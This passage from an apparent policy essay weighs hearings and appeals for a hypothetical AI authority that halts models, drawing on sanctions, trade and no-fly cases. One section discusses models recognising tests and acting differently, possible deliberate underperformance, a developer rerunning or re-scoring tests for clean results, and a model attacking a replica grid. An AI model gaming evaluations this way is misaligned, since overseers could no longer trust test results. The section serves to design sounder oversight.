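The events of 2026 could support either view. The voluntary scheme for showing the government new models relies on goodwill, but Kessler backed it with a reminder of his "tools". On the day the controls on Fable 5 ended, Anthropic promised earlier access to its models, so a halt without a hearing did not stop it from sharing more and may even have encouraged it. But promising early access to a finished model is easier than promising to report an embarrassing failure. OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face hack, but another company was the victim, so the incident might have come out anyway.

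An agency that relies on a company's goodwill may stop checking what the company says in order to keep it friendly. Davis-Besse illustrates the danger, because the regulator there accepted the owner's precautions instead of an immediate inspection. The Authority should therefore treat a developer's report as a reason to run its own test, even if it trusts the people who sent it.

### Courtesy or appeals?

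Very little of this research is about appeals. The Queensland drivers were given an explanation, asked for their opinions and thanked, but they gained no new legal rights. The American officers learned to listen, stay neutral and show respect. Most of the surveys asked people how an official had treated them, not whether they could challenge the decision in court. The limited evidence therefore supports explaining a decision politely and listening to the reply, but it gives almost no support to the idea that long litigation makes people more likely to comply.

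The Authority could do most of this after it has switched Kestrel off. On the first day, it would tell Norvane which version failed, what the model did and what would have to change. An official with the power to amend the order would then call Norvane's engineers and give them a day or two to reply in writing. The Authority would answer each of their points, including those it rejected. These steps would take a few days and would have addressed Anthropic's main complaint about the June letter. Judge Lin asked for little more in the case over the Defense Department's designation, though she wanted it done before the designation.

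A long case might even reduce a company's goodwill. MacQueen and Bradford suspect that some Scottish drivers were annoyed because the extra messages kept them at the roadside longer. A company that spends two years and several million dollars on hearings has more reason to be annoyed, particularly if it loses. The argument for a right of appeal has to rest mainly on other grounds, such as correcting mistakes.

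One of those grounds is that courtesy can mislead people. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* warns that tactics for gaining compliance need moral and legal scrutiny even when they work. Thibaut and Walker found that people will give up control over a decision if they have their say, and an official could take advantage of this by holding a friendly meeting about an order that is already final. Norvane's lawyers would probably notice, but a small developer might leave satisfied. If an impartial panel can overturn the order, the official has a reason to take the meeting seriously.

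## Does a hearing make decisions more accurate?

A hearing is good at correcting mistakes that hurt the party being heard. It is much worse at finding dangers that the authority has missed, because the party has no reason to point them out.

Norvane knows Kestrel better than the Authority does because it has the training records, the logs and the engineers who built the filter. A mistaken order also costs Norvane money every day, so it will search the Authority's evidence for errors harder than most officials would. The Authority's staff may also check more carefully if they know they must write down their reasons and that Norvane's engineers will read them.

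Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares an arbitrator who relies on his own investigation with one who hears two opposing parties, each reporting whatever suits it. In this model the second arbitrator makes better decisions, even if the first knows as much, on average, as the two parties do. An interested party's silence can also be informative. If Norvane could easily produce a log clearing Kestrel, if one existed, and doesn't, the Authority can infer that there probably isn't one.

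*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) finds that neither system is always better. In its model, each party in an adversarial hearing presents its most favourable evidence and the court decides from those two extremes, while a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. Suppose five tests of Kestrel give danger scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9 out of 10. A court that takes the midpoint of the extremes gets 5, and the investigator gets 3.4. The investigator's figure describes the typical test better, but for a catastrophic risk the score of 9 may matter most.

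A hearing depends on someone presenting the evidence. Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* assumes that parties can distort evidence at a cost, and finds that the two sides never both testify. If the evidence strongly favours one side, that side testifies. If Norvane's private tests look bad, the Authority should be the one to testify, but it may not know that the tests exist.

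Suppose the Authority tests 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. The test catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 safe ones, so the Authority halts 17 models. At the hearings, developers persuade the Authority to lift the halts on 6 safe models and 1 dangerous one. Wrongful halts fall from 9 to 3, but missed dangerous models rise from 2 to 3. The two dangerous models that passed the test don't get a hearing, because nobody asks for one.

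### Three mistakes and what they cost

In November 2004 an FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, filled in a watchlist form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. The form asked him to tick the lists she should *not* be on. He instead ticked the ones he wanted her on, and so put her on the no-fly list by accident. Judge William Alsup of the federal district court in San Francisco described the error in his ruling in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014).

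On 2 January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Ibrahim and held her for about two hours. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Officials then took her off the no-fly list, and she flew the next day. At the end of the month the State Department revoked her visa along with a batch of others. One official described the approach as "revoke first and resolve the issues later". When she asked for a correction, the government took a year to reply and did not tell her whether she was on any list.

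Ibrahim sued in January 2006. Later that year the government decided that she did not meet its standard for suspicion, but it put her back in the central database in 2007 and again in 2009, the second time under a secret exception. Kelley learned of his mistake only in September 2013, when he had to testify under oath before the trial. In January 2014, Alsup ordered the government to correct every record that the mistake had reached. By then, more than nine years had passed since Kelley filled in the form, and Ibrahim had been unable to enter the United States for nine years. Alsup found that she had good reason to suspect the form had caused her visa troubles, but he did not find that it had. The U.S. Department of Justice's *DHS v. Ibrahim* (2019) shows that the two sides were still arguing in 2019 over whether the government had acted in bad faith.

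Officials fixed the no-fly entry within hours, without any hearing. But they did not ask how it had got there, so nobody found the cause until a lawsuit forced officials to look for it. An AI authority could easily do the same, by lifting a halt after a phone call but leaving the faulty test in use for the next model.

The second error took much less time to correct. On 14 January 2021 the US Defense Department listed Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company", which barred Americans from holding its shares. It gave no explanation. Xiaomi sued two weeks later, and the department then had to produce its reasons, which filled two pages. *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows that the department had misquoted the law and relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report: the company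 was investing in 5G and AI, and its chief executive had won an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

Xiaomi replied that its competitors also sold phones with 5G and AI, and that more than 500 entrepreneurs had won the award, including the maker of a well-known chili sauce and the head of a baby formula company. By mid-February the company had lost about $10 billion in market value, and late that month a large European customer pulled out of a planned partnership. The judge blocked the listing on 12 March, 57 days after the department announced it. In May lawyers for both sides proposed an order to end the case.

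Xiaomi could have told the Defense Department about the chili sauce in a letter. The case is weaker support for the idea that officials check more carefully when they may have to defend their reasons, because the department knew that companies could sue over these listings and still got the law wrong. Five years later, it wrote the four-page memo on Anthropic that Judge Lin found thin.

The third case concerned nuclear weapons, so the stakes were closer to those of an AI catastrophe. On 9 October 2009 the British Treasury ordered the whole financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The order applied immediately and effectively shut down the bank's British business. The bank lost in the High Court in 2010 and in the Court of Appeal in 2011, but the UK Supreme Court set the order aside on 19 June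 2013, three years and eight months after the Treasury made it.

In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the judges held by six votes to three that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order against it. The majority reasoned that a warning would not have defeated the order's purpose, since the bank could rearrange its affairs as easily after the order as before it. The three dissenters thought Parliament had deliberately left out a prior hearing and given the bank a right to go to court instead. The judges also held, by five votes to four, that singling out one bank was arbitrary because comparable banks posed the same risk.

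A hearing would have given Bank Mellat a chance to correct at least one mistake. The Treasury originally believed that the Iranian government owned 80% of the bank, according to a case summary of *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 1)* (2013). A bank can answer such a claim in a day. McNair International's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* reports that the Supreme Court also read the lower court's closed judgment, which dealt with secret evidence, and found nothing in it that could have affected its reasoning on the main appeal.

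### What the court cases leave out

These three cases don't show how often officials make mistakes, because people are more likely to sue when they expect to win, and officials may give up a weak case before a court can rule. In *FBI v. Fikre*, for example, the government took a man off the no-fly list in 2016, while his case was open, and then argued that the courts had nothing left to decide (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023). The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2024. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled against a group of other people on the list, holding that the criteria were not too vague merely because they require predicting future crimes (Justia, *Kashem v. Barr*, 2019). Delistings after a review by the UN Ombudsperson are selected in the same way.

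Court records also leave out nearly every missed danger. Ibrahim could sue because she was on a list by mistake. If Kelley's form had kept a real terrorist off the no-fly list, the terrorist would not have sued, and no court would have recorded the mistake.

A party can also win without showing that the authority was wrong about the facts. The judge in the Xiaomi case found that the company did not meet the legal definition, but he had only the department's two facts and Xiaomi's answers to them. In a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), Republican lawmakers have since asked the department to add more Chinese companies, including Xiaomi, to a newer list of the same kind. Xiaomi replied that it sells only civilian and commercial products, according to ARY News' *Xiaomi rejects US lawmakers' push to add firm to Pentagon military list*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes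 that companies on the newer list can at least submit evidence and ask the department to reconsider.

Bank Mellat's victory is even harder to interpret. If several banks posed the same risk, the Treasury may have been wrong to cut off one of them, or wrong to leave the others alone. This problem also arises when a developer points out that rival models have the same fault as its own. Anthropic made that kind of comparison in June 2026, when it disputed the jailbreak finding. The fault may be harmless, or the regulator may have to halt more models.

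### Experiments on finding the facts

Experiments avoid the problem of selected cases because researchers know the right answer or can at least choose who gets which procedure. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, set up mock disputes that depended on a hidden fact. In some disputes the opposing parties ran the questioning, and in others the judge did.

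The judge's own questioning was better at bringing out a fact when one side knew it and the other had no clue, but the adversarial hearing did better when the other side had a hint, presumably because a party with a hint knows what to ask. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) used the same data to study how decision-makers cope in the cases where the fact never came out.

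A failed test on Norvane's computers, known only to its staff, is the first kind of hidden fact. The Authority would do better to question the engineers and demand the records itself than to wait for Norvane's lawyers to present their case. If a former employee or an outside tester has some hint of the failure, the Authority should let that person suggest questions. The experiments used small, artificial disputes, and real companies have far more at stake, so the results are only a rough guide.

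The second experiment was a randomised trial that the law professor Daniel Ho began in 2014 with the food safety department of King County, which includes Seattle. Half of the inspectors spent one day a week, for 16 weeks, visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored violations separately and then compared their scores. The department used their disagreements to decide what to cover in training.

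The inspectors disagreed nearly 60% of the time when they looked at the same kitchen together. When they visited alone, the inspectors in the trial found 17 to 19% more violations than before, relative to the other inspectors. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite anything, so scores also became more consistent. Nobody knew the true number of violations, so this shows more detection but not necessarily greater accuracy. But inspectors are fairly unlikely to imagine a violation such as raw chicken at the wrong temperature, so at least some of the extra violations were probably real.

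The improvement came from a second official, without any involvement from the restaurants. The second official helped catch problems that the first would have missed, which a hearing rarely does. Ho also cites evidence from nuclear safety, a field closer to catastrophic risk, where inspectors' rates of detecting violations varied from below 10% to above 60%.

Outside experts can also inform a decision, and they can supply reasons for refusal that an applicant probably wouldn't. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* describes a field experiment in which 336 scientists commented on US patent applications. Examiners who received the comments searched the scientific literature more and were less likely to grant the patent at first.

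A second review can also fail to improve decisions. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals had reviewers check a sample of its decisions before issuing them. Data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 show that these reviews had no appreciable effect on how many veterans appealed or how often a court sent a case back. The board wanted a high accuracy score, and a reviewer who found many errors would have lowered it.

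### Disputes over AI test results

The result of testing an AI model depends on who does the test and how. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same harmful requests in different wordings. On average, the models carried out 18% of the plain requests, 12% when told that the situation was real, and 13% when told that a grader would assess the answer. One small model, Qwen2-7B, became 30 percentage points more likely to help when told that the situation was hypothetical.

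The results also depended on how the answers were scored. When Nayan and colleagues searched the answers for key words, only 1 of 140 comparisons showed a significant effect of wording. When they had another AI model judge the answers, 21 did. A regulator who relied on the keyword search would have concluded that wording hardly mattered. All these models were small by current standards, and a frontier model may react less or differently.

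A model may also recognise that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed-source families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model did best. The scores depend on prompting, since questions that brought out the ability in one model could produce results little better than chance in another.

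Researchers disagree about how much it matters that a model can tell it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, which suggests that a model can recognise a test without acting differently.

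If recognition does change behaviour, it can push the result either way. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has consequences. So Norvane could argue that Kestrel attacked the replica grid only because it knew that the grid was fake, and it might be right. Some of its likely replies would be useful and misleading at once:

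| Norvane's reply | What it could correct | What it could obscure |
|---|---|---|
| "You tested an old filter" | A finding about a version that no longer runs | The new filter may block only the instructions in the Authority's report |
| "Your scorer counted refusals as attacks" | A plain scoring error | Norvane may have tried several scorers and chosen the kindest |
| "Kestrel knew the grid was a replica" | A test that provoked behaviour nobody would see in real use | The same doubt applies to every test that Kestrel passed |
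| "We ran it again and nothing happened" | A fluke or a fault in the set-up | Norvane may have repeated the test until it got a clean result |

The last reply is the easiest to abuse. Suppose Kestrel attacks the grid in 20% of runs. A series of five runs then has about a 33% chance of containing no attacks. If Norvane runs three such series and reports only the best, it has about a 70% chance of being able to report one with no attacks. The Authority can prevent this by agreeing on the prompts, the scorer and the number of runs beforehand, and by requiring Norvane to hand over every run.

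Even an honest series of failures is weaker evidence of what Kestrel can do than one success. If Kestrel has switched off a realistic grid once, it is able to do so, and fifty later runs without a shutdown only show that it doesn't do so every time. Norvane would therefore do best to dispute that the grid was realistic, for example by arguing that it used a factory password.

Norvane could also produce evidence that the Authority can't get alone. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Only someone with access to Kestrel's internals could try this on Kestrel. The method may not work as well on a model that wasn't deliberately trained to behave differently in tests. But if Norvane claims that Kestrel was only reacting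 to a test, the Authority could reasonably ask Norvane to run the experiment with an official present.

Norvane will never complain that a test was too easy, so somebody else has to challenge a pass that resulted from clumsy prompts or from Kestrel deliberately underperforming. The Authority could have a second team, which hasn't seen the first team's prompts, recheck each important pass. It could judge that team by the dangers it finds and can reproduce, so that the team doesn't end up like the reviewers at the veterans' board. In June 2026 such a team could have tried Amazon's jailbreak on harder targets than the ones Anthropic used for its defence.

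## Does due process keep an international regime alive or wear it out?

Supporters of due process expect it to keep states in a regime, critics expect powerful members to turn against any reviewer who often rules against them, and both can point to real cases.

### The UN list of suspected terrorists

In 1999 the UN Security Council ordered every country to freeze the assets of the Taliban, and it soon extended the order to al-Qaida. A committee of the Council's 15 members kept the list of those covered. Any government could propose a name, which was added unless a committee member objected. People on the list could not travel abroad or use their bank accounts, with exceptions for things like living costs.

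They got no warning, in case they emptied their accounts first, and they got no hearing afterwards. Until 2006 only a government could ask the committee to remove a name, and every member had to agree to the removal.

Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in Campione, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. After the committee listed him in 2001, Swiss prosecutors investigated him and closed the case in 2005 for lack of evidence. He stayed on the list until 2009, and for about six years Switzerland would not let him cross its territory, so he could hardly leave the enclave.

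Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the committee also listed in 2001, did the most to change the system. The European Union carried out UN listings through its own regulations, so he sued in the EU's courts. In September 2008 the highest, the Court of Justice, annulled the EU's freeze on his assets. The judges accepted that the EU could freeze the money without warning, but ruled that it should have given Kadi its reasons afterwards and a real chance to contest them. They left the freeze in place for three months so the EU could correct the procedure.

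The European Commission sent Kadi the UN committee's short summary of reasons, read his reply and listed him again. A lower EU court annulled that decision in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in July 2013. It held that the EU needed at least one specific reason supported by enough evidence. The EU had little evidence because it had only the summary. The ruling hardly mattered to Kadi by then, because the UN committee had removed him from its list nine months earlier.

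### The Ombudsperson

Kadi got off the UN list through an independent Ombudsperson. The Security Council created the office in December 2009 to review requests for removal, according to the UN website. At first the Ombudsperson could only gather information and report on it, and a single committee member could still keep a name on the list.

In June 2011 the Council reversed the default. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name now comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. As of May 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

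The case of Lionel Dumont, the latest person to win removal in the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur soumis en application de la résolution 2734* (2025), illustrates the steps:

1. The Ombudsperson accepted the request and sent it to the committee on 28 December 2023.
2. Governments had until 28 June 2024 to supply information. This stage normally lasts four months, with a possible extension of two.
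3. The Ombudsperson then discussed the allegations with Dumont's side, and sent the committee a report on 28 October. In this stage the Ombudsperson usually tries to interview the person face to face.
4. He presented the report to the committee on 23 December.
5. Sixty days later, on 21 February 2025, the committee removed the name. Dumont received a redacted copy of the report in March.

The process took 421 days, and the three most recent finished cases averaged 397 days. The sanctions remain in force throughout, so this is a halt-first system without a stay. The process is slow for the person waiting, even though it involves no courtroom and no second appeal.

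By 28 March 2025, the office had accepted 112 requests, and 105 had gone all the way to a decision. Comparing its figures with those that the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) gave seven years earlier shows a large change:

| | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to August 2018 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
| August 2018 to March 2025 | 15 | 16 | 48% |
| Total | 72 | 33 | 69% |

The early figures suggest that the list contained many names the committee could no longer justify but had not removed on its own initiative. They don't show how many of the original listings were mistakes, because the Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list today, and a person may have left a terrorist group since being listed. The later fall could mean that the strongest requests came first, or that governments now supply better evidence.

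The Ombudsperson's office is weaker than its record suggests. According to the Charity & Security Network, UN human rights expert Ben Emmerson complained in 2012 that the Ombudsperson could not decide cases or force governments to hand over information. A group of states proposed that some listings expire after 36 months and that listed people see the evidence against them. A review in the Cyber Policy Portal's database found the Ombudsperson's contract and staffing inadequate for a role that requires independence.

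Those problems persisted in March 2025, when Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, reported that he was still on a consultant's contract that depended on the UN's budget. He had postponed one interview because there was no money for the trip, and slow translation was delaying decisions. He had already submitted his resignation. During an earlier vacancy, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson had operated only informally until a successor arrived, and a right of review is of little use during such a gap.

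### What is the process for?

In *Due process in the United Nations* (2016), the international lawyer Devika Hovell argues that the UN has damaged its authority by resisting due process. Her two examples are the sanctions list and the cholera epidemic that broke out in Haiti in 2010 after UN peacekeepers arrived. The UN refused to hear the cholera victims' claims for compensation.

Hovell objects to the usual legal approach, which looks for a treaty or custom that obliges the UN to offer certain rights. She asks instead what the process should achieve, and distinguishes three values:

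- The instrumentalist value is better decisions. On this view, Nada needed someone who could ask the Swiss prosecutors why they had closed the case.
- The dignitarian value is respect for the person affected. Nada should have heard the reasons and been able to answer them, even if his answer would have changed nothing.
- The public interest value concerns everyone else, who need some assurance that the Council is using its power properly.

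*Due Process and the Iraq Sanctions*, a response to Hovell, notes that the right procedure depends on which value matters most in a given setting. The Ombudsperson does fairly well on the first two values, because the office does its own investigating and talks to the person or a representative. It does badly on the third, because its full reports are confidential. In September 2024 one state suggested publishing the reports on people the committee had removed from the sanctions list. Malanjum was wary because governments might then share less information in future cases.

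Hovell does not think courts are the best way to supply due process at the UN. Antonios Tzanakopoulos (2016) replied in *Theorizing or Negotiating the Law* that the UN already had a fairly robust system of due process by 2016, and that it had grown out of lawsuits in national and regional courts, which put pressure on the Council. The two claims are compatible, because the Ombudsperson may be a better reviewer than a court in Luxembourg even if the Council might never have created the office without that court's ruling.

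### Did the reform save the sanctions?

The dates support Tzanakopoulos. The Council created the Ombudsperson 15 months after the first *Kadi* judgment and strengthened the office less than nine months after the EU's lower court ruled for Kadi again. Sanctions on bank accounts work only if most financial centres apply them. If EU courts had kept annulling listings, people on the UN list could have moved their money through Europe, and other countries might have asked why they should still enforce the sanctions.

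But in 2013 the Court of Justice held that the improved UN procedure still did not give people effective judicial protection. If the Ombudsperson protected the regime, it was probably by removing the weakest listings before courcould rule on them. The threat to the regime may also have been smaller than it looked, because European governments wanted to keep the sanctions going. After losing in court in 2008, the EU listed Kadi again within three months.

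The other UN sanctions lists are a useful comparison because none of them has an Ombudsperson. People on those lists apply to a "focal point", an office in the UN secretariat that was set up to pass requests on to governments. It had received 124 requests by 5 March 2024 (United Nations, 2024). Later that year, the Council strengthened the procedure somewhat, but committees can still refuse a request without overruling an independent recommendation.

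The other lists have survived anyway. The Iraq committee was still revising its list in October 2026, according to a UN notice on the Bahamas Customs website. So an international blacklist can last for decades with very little due process.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the terrorism list included many private individuals and charities, some with homes or money in Europe, who could sue there and win public sympathy. Other lists contain more generals, ministers and arms traders. European judges can apply the reasoning in *Kadi* to every list, but fewer people on the other lists have brought cases that embarrassed the Council. Due process may have been necessary only for the terrorism list.

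Whether a regime survives also depends on what counts as survival, since a sanctions list can remain in force but go out of date. At a Council briefing in February 2026, France pointed out that the terrorism committee had added only one name in three years. Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* (2026) also recalls a warning from Denmark, which had chaired the committee, that a list without the current terrorist leaders risks losing its effect. Governments might be proposing fewer names because an Ombudsperson could later ask them for evidence. But a wider dispute in the Council has affected lists both with and without an Ombudsperson. Council members could not agree on who should chair the sanctions committees in 2026, and by July the posts had been empty for longer than ever before, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

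### The trade court that lost its judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gave its members far more process than the UN gave Kadi. From 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute before a panel could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven people. Its ruling became binding unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it, so in practice no country could block a ruling.

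The United States came to think that the Appellate Body was making up rules. One long dispute concerned "zeroing", a way of calculating whether a foreign company is dumping, or selling its goods too cheaply. Suppose a company makes two equal sales in America, one at $10 below its home price and one at $10 above it. On average, there is no dumping. With zeroing, officials count the second sale as zero instead of minus $10, so the average dumping is $5, and the importer may have to pay a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. American officials replied that their country had never agreed to give it up.

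They also complained that the tribunal missed its 90-day deadline and treated its own past rulings as precedents. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so any one country can block an appointment. The United States blocked every appointment from 2017 on, and in December 2019 the tribunal fell below the three judges it needed to hear a case.

Leaving the appeals tribunal without judges did more damage than abolishing appeals would have, because a panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending. A country that loses can appeal and wait indefinitely. Indonesia appealed in December 2022 after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore. In 2020, the EU and some other members agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the agreement doesn't bind other countries.

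American officials may have had other motives. Their country lost many of the disputes over import duties, and it might have resented any tribunal that ruled against it, even a cautious one. But presidents of both parties kept up the complaints, and the United States stayed in the WTO. It wanted the trade rules but not this court. Whether a country thought the judges had invented an obligation depended partly on whether it had lost the case, and that will be true of any treaty with vague wording.

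### Caribbean governments and death row

In the late 1990s three Caribbean governments left international systems that had let prisoners complain about human rights violations. The dispute began with a ruling by the Privy Council, the London court that was still the highest court for several former British colonies. In *Pratt and Morgan*, it held that keeping a prisoner on death row for more than five years was inhuman treatment. Jamaica and its neighbours then had to commute hundreds of death sentences to life imprisonment, according to Diplomat Magazine's *Human Rights, Human Wrongs*.

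Prisoners could also petition the UN Human Rights Committee or a similar commission for the Americas. These bodies asked governments not to execute anyone whose case was still open, but often took a long time to decide. The Privy Council later made it unlawful in Jamaica to execute a prisoner with a pending petition. If the national appeals took three years and the international petition took two and a half, the five years would pass before the government could carry out the sentence. A prisoner who lost every argument could therefore still avoid execution.

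Governments first tried to set time limits for the petitions. Jamaica withdrew from the UN petition system in 1997. Trinidad and Tobago left in 1998 and rejoined the same day, with a reservation that excluded complaints about death sentences. Guyana did much the same the next year. But the UN committee ruled in 1999 that Trinidad's reservation was invalid, and in 2000 Trinidad left for good, so prisoners not sentenced to death also lost the right to petition. By then Trinidad had also left the American Convention on Human Rights.

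Laurence Helfer, a law professor, calls this a case of "overlegalization" in *Overlegalizing Human Rights* (2002). He applies the term to treaties whose rules or review procedures constrain governments so much that they disobey or leave. This is evidence against strong due process, because long review and the duty to wait for it were a large part of the problem. But the delay became such a problem for governments because of a substantive change, the five-year limit, which came from a court they could not easily overrule. Many people would also consider the rulings right because they saved lives. A human rights court may reasonably accept the risk that a government will leave, but a body that guards against catastrophe has less freedom to do so, because the state that leaves may be the one building the dangerous model.

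### Croatia's appeal under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, offered a much narrower appeal. Its compliance committee had an enforcement branch, a quasi-judicial panel that could suspend a country from trading emission permits. The deadlines were short. A country had four weeks to answer the charge and four more to answer the preliminary finding, and the branch then had two weeks to decide. In Romania's case, the final decision came 102 days after the expert reviewers' report, according to the dates in the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol*.

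A country could appeal against a decision about its emissions target only if it believed the branch had denied it due process. The decision stood during the appeal, which went to the annual meeting of all the parties. The meeting could override the branch by a three-quarters majority and send the case back.

Croatia's Kyoto target was to limit its annual emissions to 95% of their level in a base year. It had added 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to that year's total, which would have let it emit about 3.3 million tonnes more each year. Expert reviewers objected that the treaty's accounting rules did not allow the addition, as the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol* explains. On 26 November 2009 the treaty's enforcement branch agreed and suspended Croatia from emissions trading.

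Croatia appealed in January 2010 "for the reason of denial of due process" (submission published by the UN climate secretariat, UNFCCC 2010). But the underlying disagreement was about whether Croatia could count the 3.5 million tonnes. Even when appeals are limited to procedure, a state can present a substantive complaint as a procedural one.

The appeal body was also slow. The parties failed to finish the case at their meeting in Cancún that December and put it on the agenda for the next one. Croatia withdrew the appeal on 4 August 2011, after almost 19 months, according to the UNFCCC (2012). It then accepted the reviewers' conclusions, and the branch restored Croatia's right to trade in early 2012. Romania, which had not appealed, submitted a plan to fix its problem and regained the right to trade within 11 months of the final decision against it. Croatia took about 26 months, although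 the two cases were different.

The delay did little harm to the regime because Croatia remained suspended during the appeal, and a suspension takes effect without the state's cooperation. But Croatia also had to submit a plan to correct its accounts, which did require its cooperation. When it ignored the deadline of 2 March 2010, the branch could only report this to the other parties.

No country left Kyoto because of the enforcement branch, but the branch couldn't keep countries committed either. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in December 2011. Japan and Russia refused to take on new targets for the next period. They objected mainly to the cost and to the largest emitters having no binding targets, and a fair hearing doesn't help much with either complaint.

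### What researchers have found

These cases are famous partly because something went wrong, so they may give a distorted picture. The negotiation researchers Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman looked for broader patterns in trade talks by coding how closely negotiators kept to principles such as transparency, fair representation, fair treatment and voluntary agreement. Talks that followed these principles more closely tended to produce more effective agreements.

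That is some support for fair procedure, but it concerns how states write the rules, not how an authority applies them. The causation may also be reversed, since countries whose interests already coincide find it easy to be open and polite. The two researchers' study of 16 peace agreements from the early 1990s found that equal terms for the parties were especially important to whether peace lasted. An AI treaty that gave every accused state a perfect hearing but held only some states to the rules would do badly by this standard.

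Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019) ran a survey experiment on public confidence in international bodies in four countries in different parts of the world. People read randomly varied descriptions of a body's procedure, such as how open it was, or its performance, such as how well it solved problems, and then said how much confidence they had in it. Both procedure and performance affected confidence. The number of qualities that mattered was highest for economic bodies, lower for security bodies and lowest for climate bodies.

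Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of treaties. However, people who read a paragraph about an unfamiliar body may react to details they would never notice in the news. Governments, not survey respondents, decide whether to leave a treaty, and few voters followed the appointment of WTO judges. The experiment also mostly tested procedures for making policy, and a right to appeal a sanction might affect people differently.

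### Correcting errors and making new rules

A review can protect a party from a mistake, for example by checking whether the facts in the committee's file are true. It can also settle what the treaty requires, which changes the obligations of every member. States seem to tolerate the first much better:

| Review | Did the contested measure apply in the meantime? | What could the reviewer do? | What did states do? |
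|---|---|---|---|
| UN Ombudsperson | Yes | Recommend removing one name | Followed the recommendations but underfunded the office |
| Kyoto appeal | Yes | Send a case back because of unfair procedure | Left the only appeal unresolved until Croatia withdrew it |
| WTO Appellate Body | No | Interpret trade rules in ways that later rulings followed | One state disabled it |
| Caribbean petitions | No, governments were expected to wait | Interpret human rights treaties | Three governments withdrew |

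The two reviews that states attacked also both suspended the measure while under way. Four cases are too few to tell whether the new obligations or the suspension did more to provoke the backlash. The zeroing dispute suggests that the obligations mattered most to the United States, while in the Caribbean the delay was at least as important.

The *Kadi* judgments partly fit both groups. The judges protected one man from an unproven accusation, but they also imposed a new duty on the EU and, indirectly, on the Security Council. The Council disliked this but still responded by improving its procedure. The duty may have been easier to accept because checking a few names a year required almost nothing of the members, and they kept the power to add names without a hearing.

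In an AI treaty, correcting errors would be hard to separate from making rules. Suppose a treaty bans training above a certain amount of computing power, and inspectors accuse a state of crossing that limit. The state replies that it did two separate training runs, each just below the limit. A panel can check the computing records without adding to anyone's obligations. But if the second run continued from the first, the panel has to decide whether they count as one run, and other states will want to take that decision into account when they plan their next models.

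The treaty could let the panel decide that question for the case at hand and leave the general rule to a vote of the members. States would then have less reason to fear a court that keeps extending their duties. But two panels might treat similar training runs differently, and the state that got the stricter ruling would have good grounds to call the system unfair. If the members can't agree on a rule, the panels will end up making one anyway.

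## How much process can a body guarding against catastrophe afford?

Until a panel rules on an order, the model in dispute either runs or stays off, and either choice may be a mistake. Judges and economists have long compared the harm from such mistakes, and their method gives a rough idea of how much process an AI authority can safely allow before it acts.

To decide how much process is due, American courts weigh the private interest, the risk of error and the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. George Eldridge, a worker with back trouble and chronic anxiety, had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, told him that he seemed to have recovered, and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that they had enough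 already, and they stopped his benefits. He sued, arguing that *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a welfare case, entitled him to a full hearing before the benefits stopped. Two lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court ruled that he was not entitled to one.

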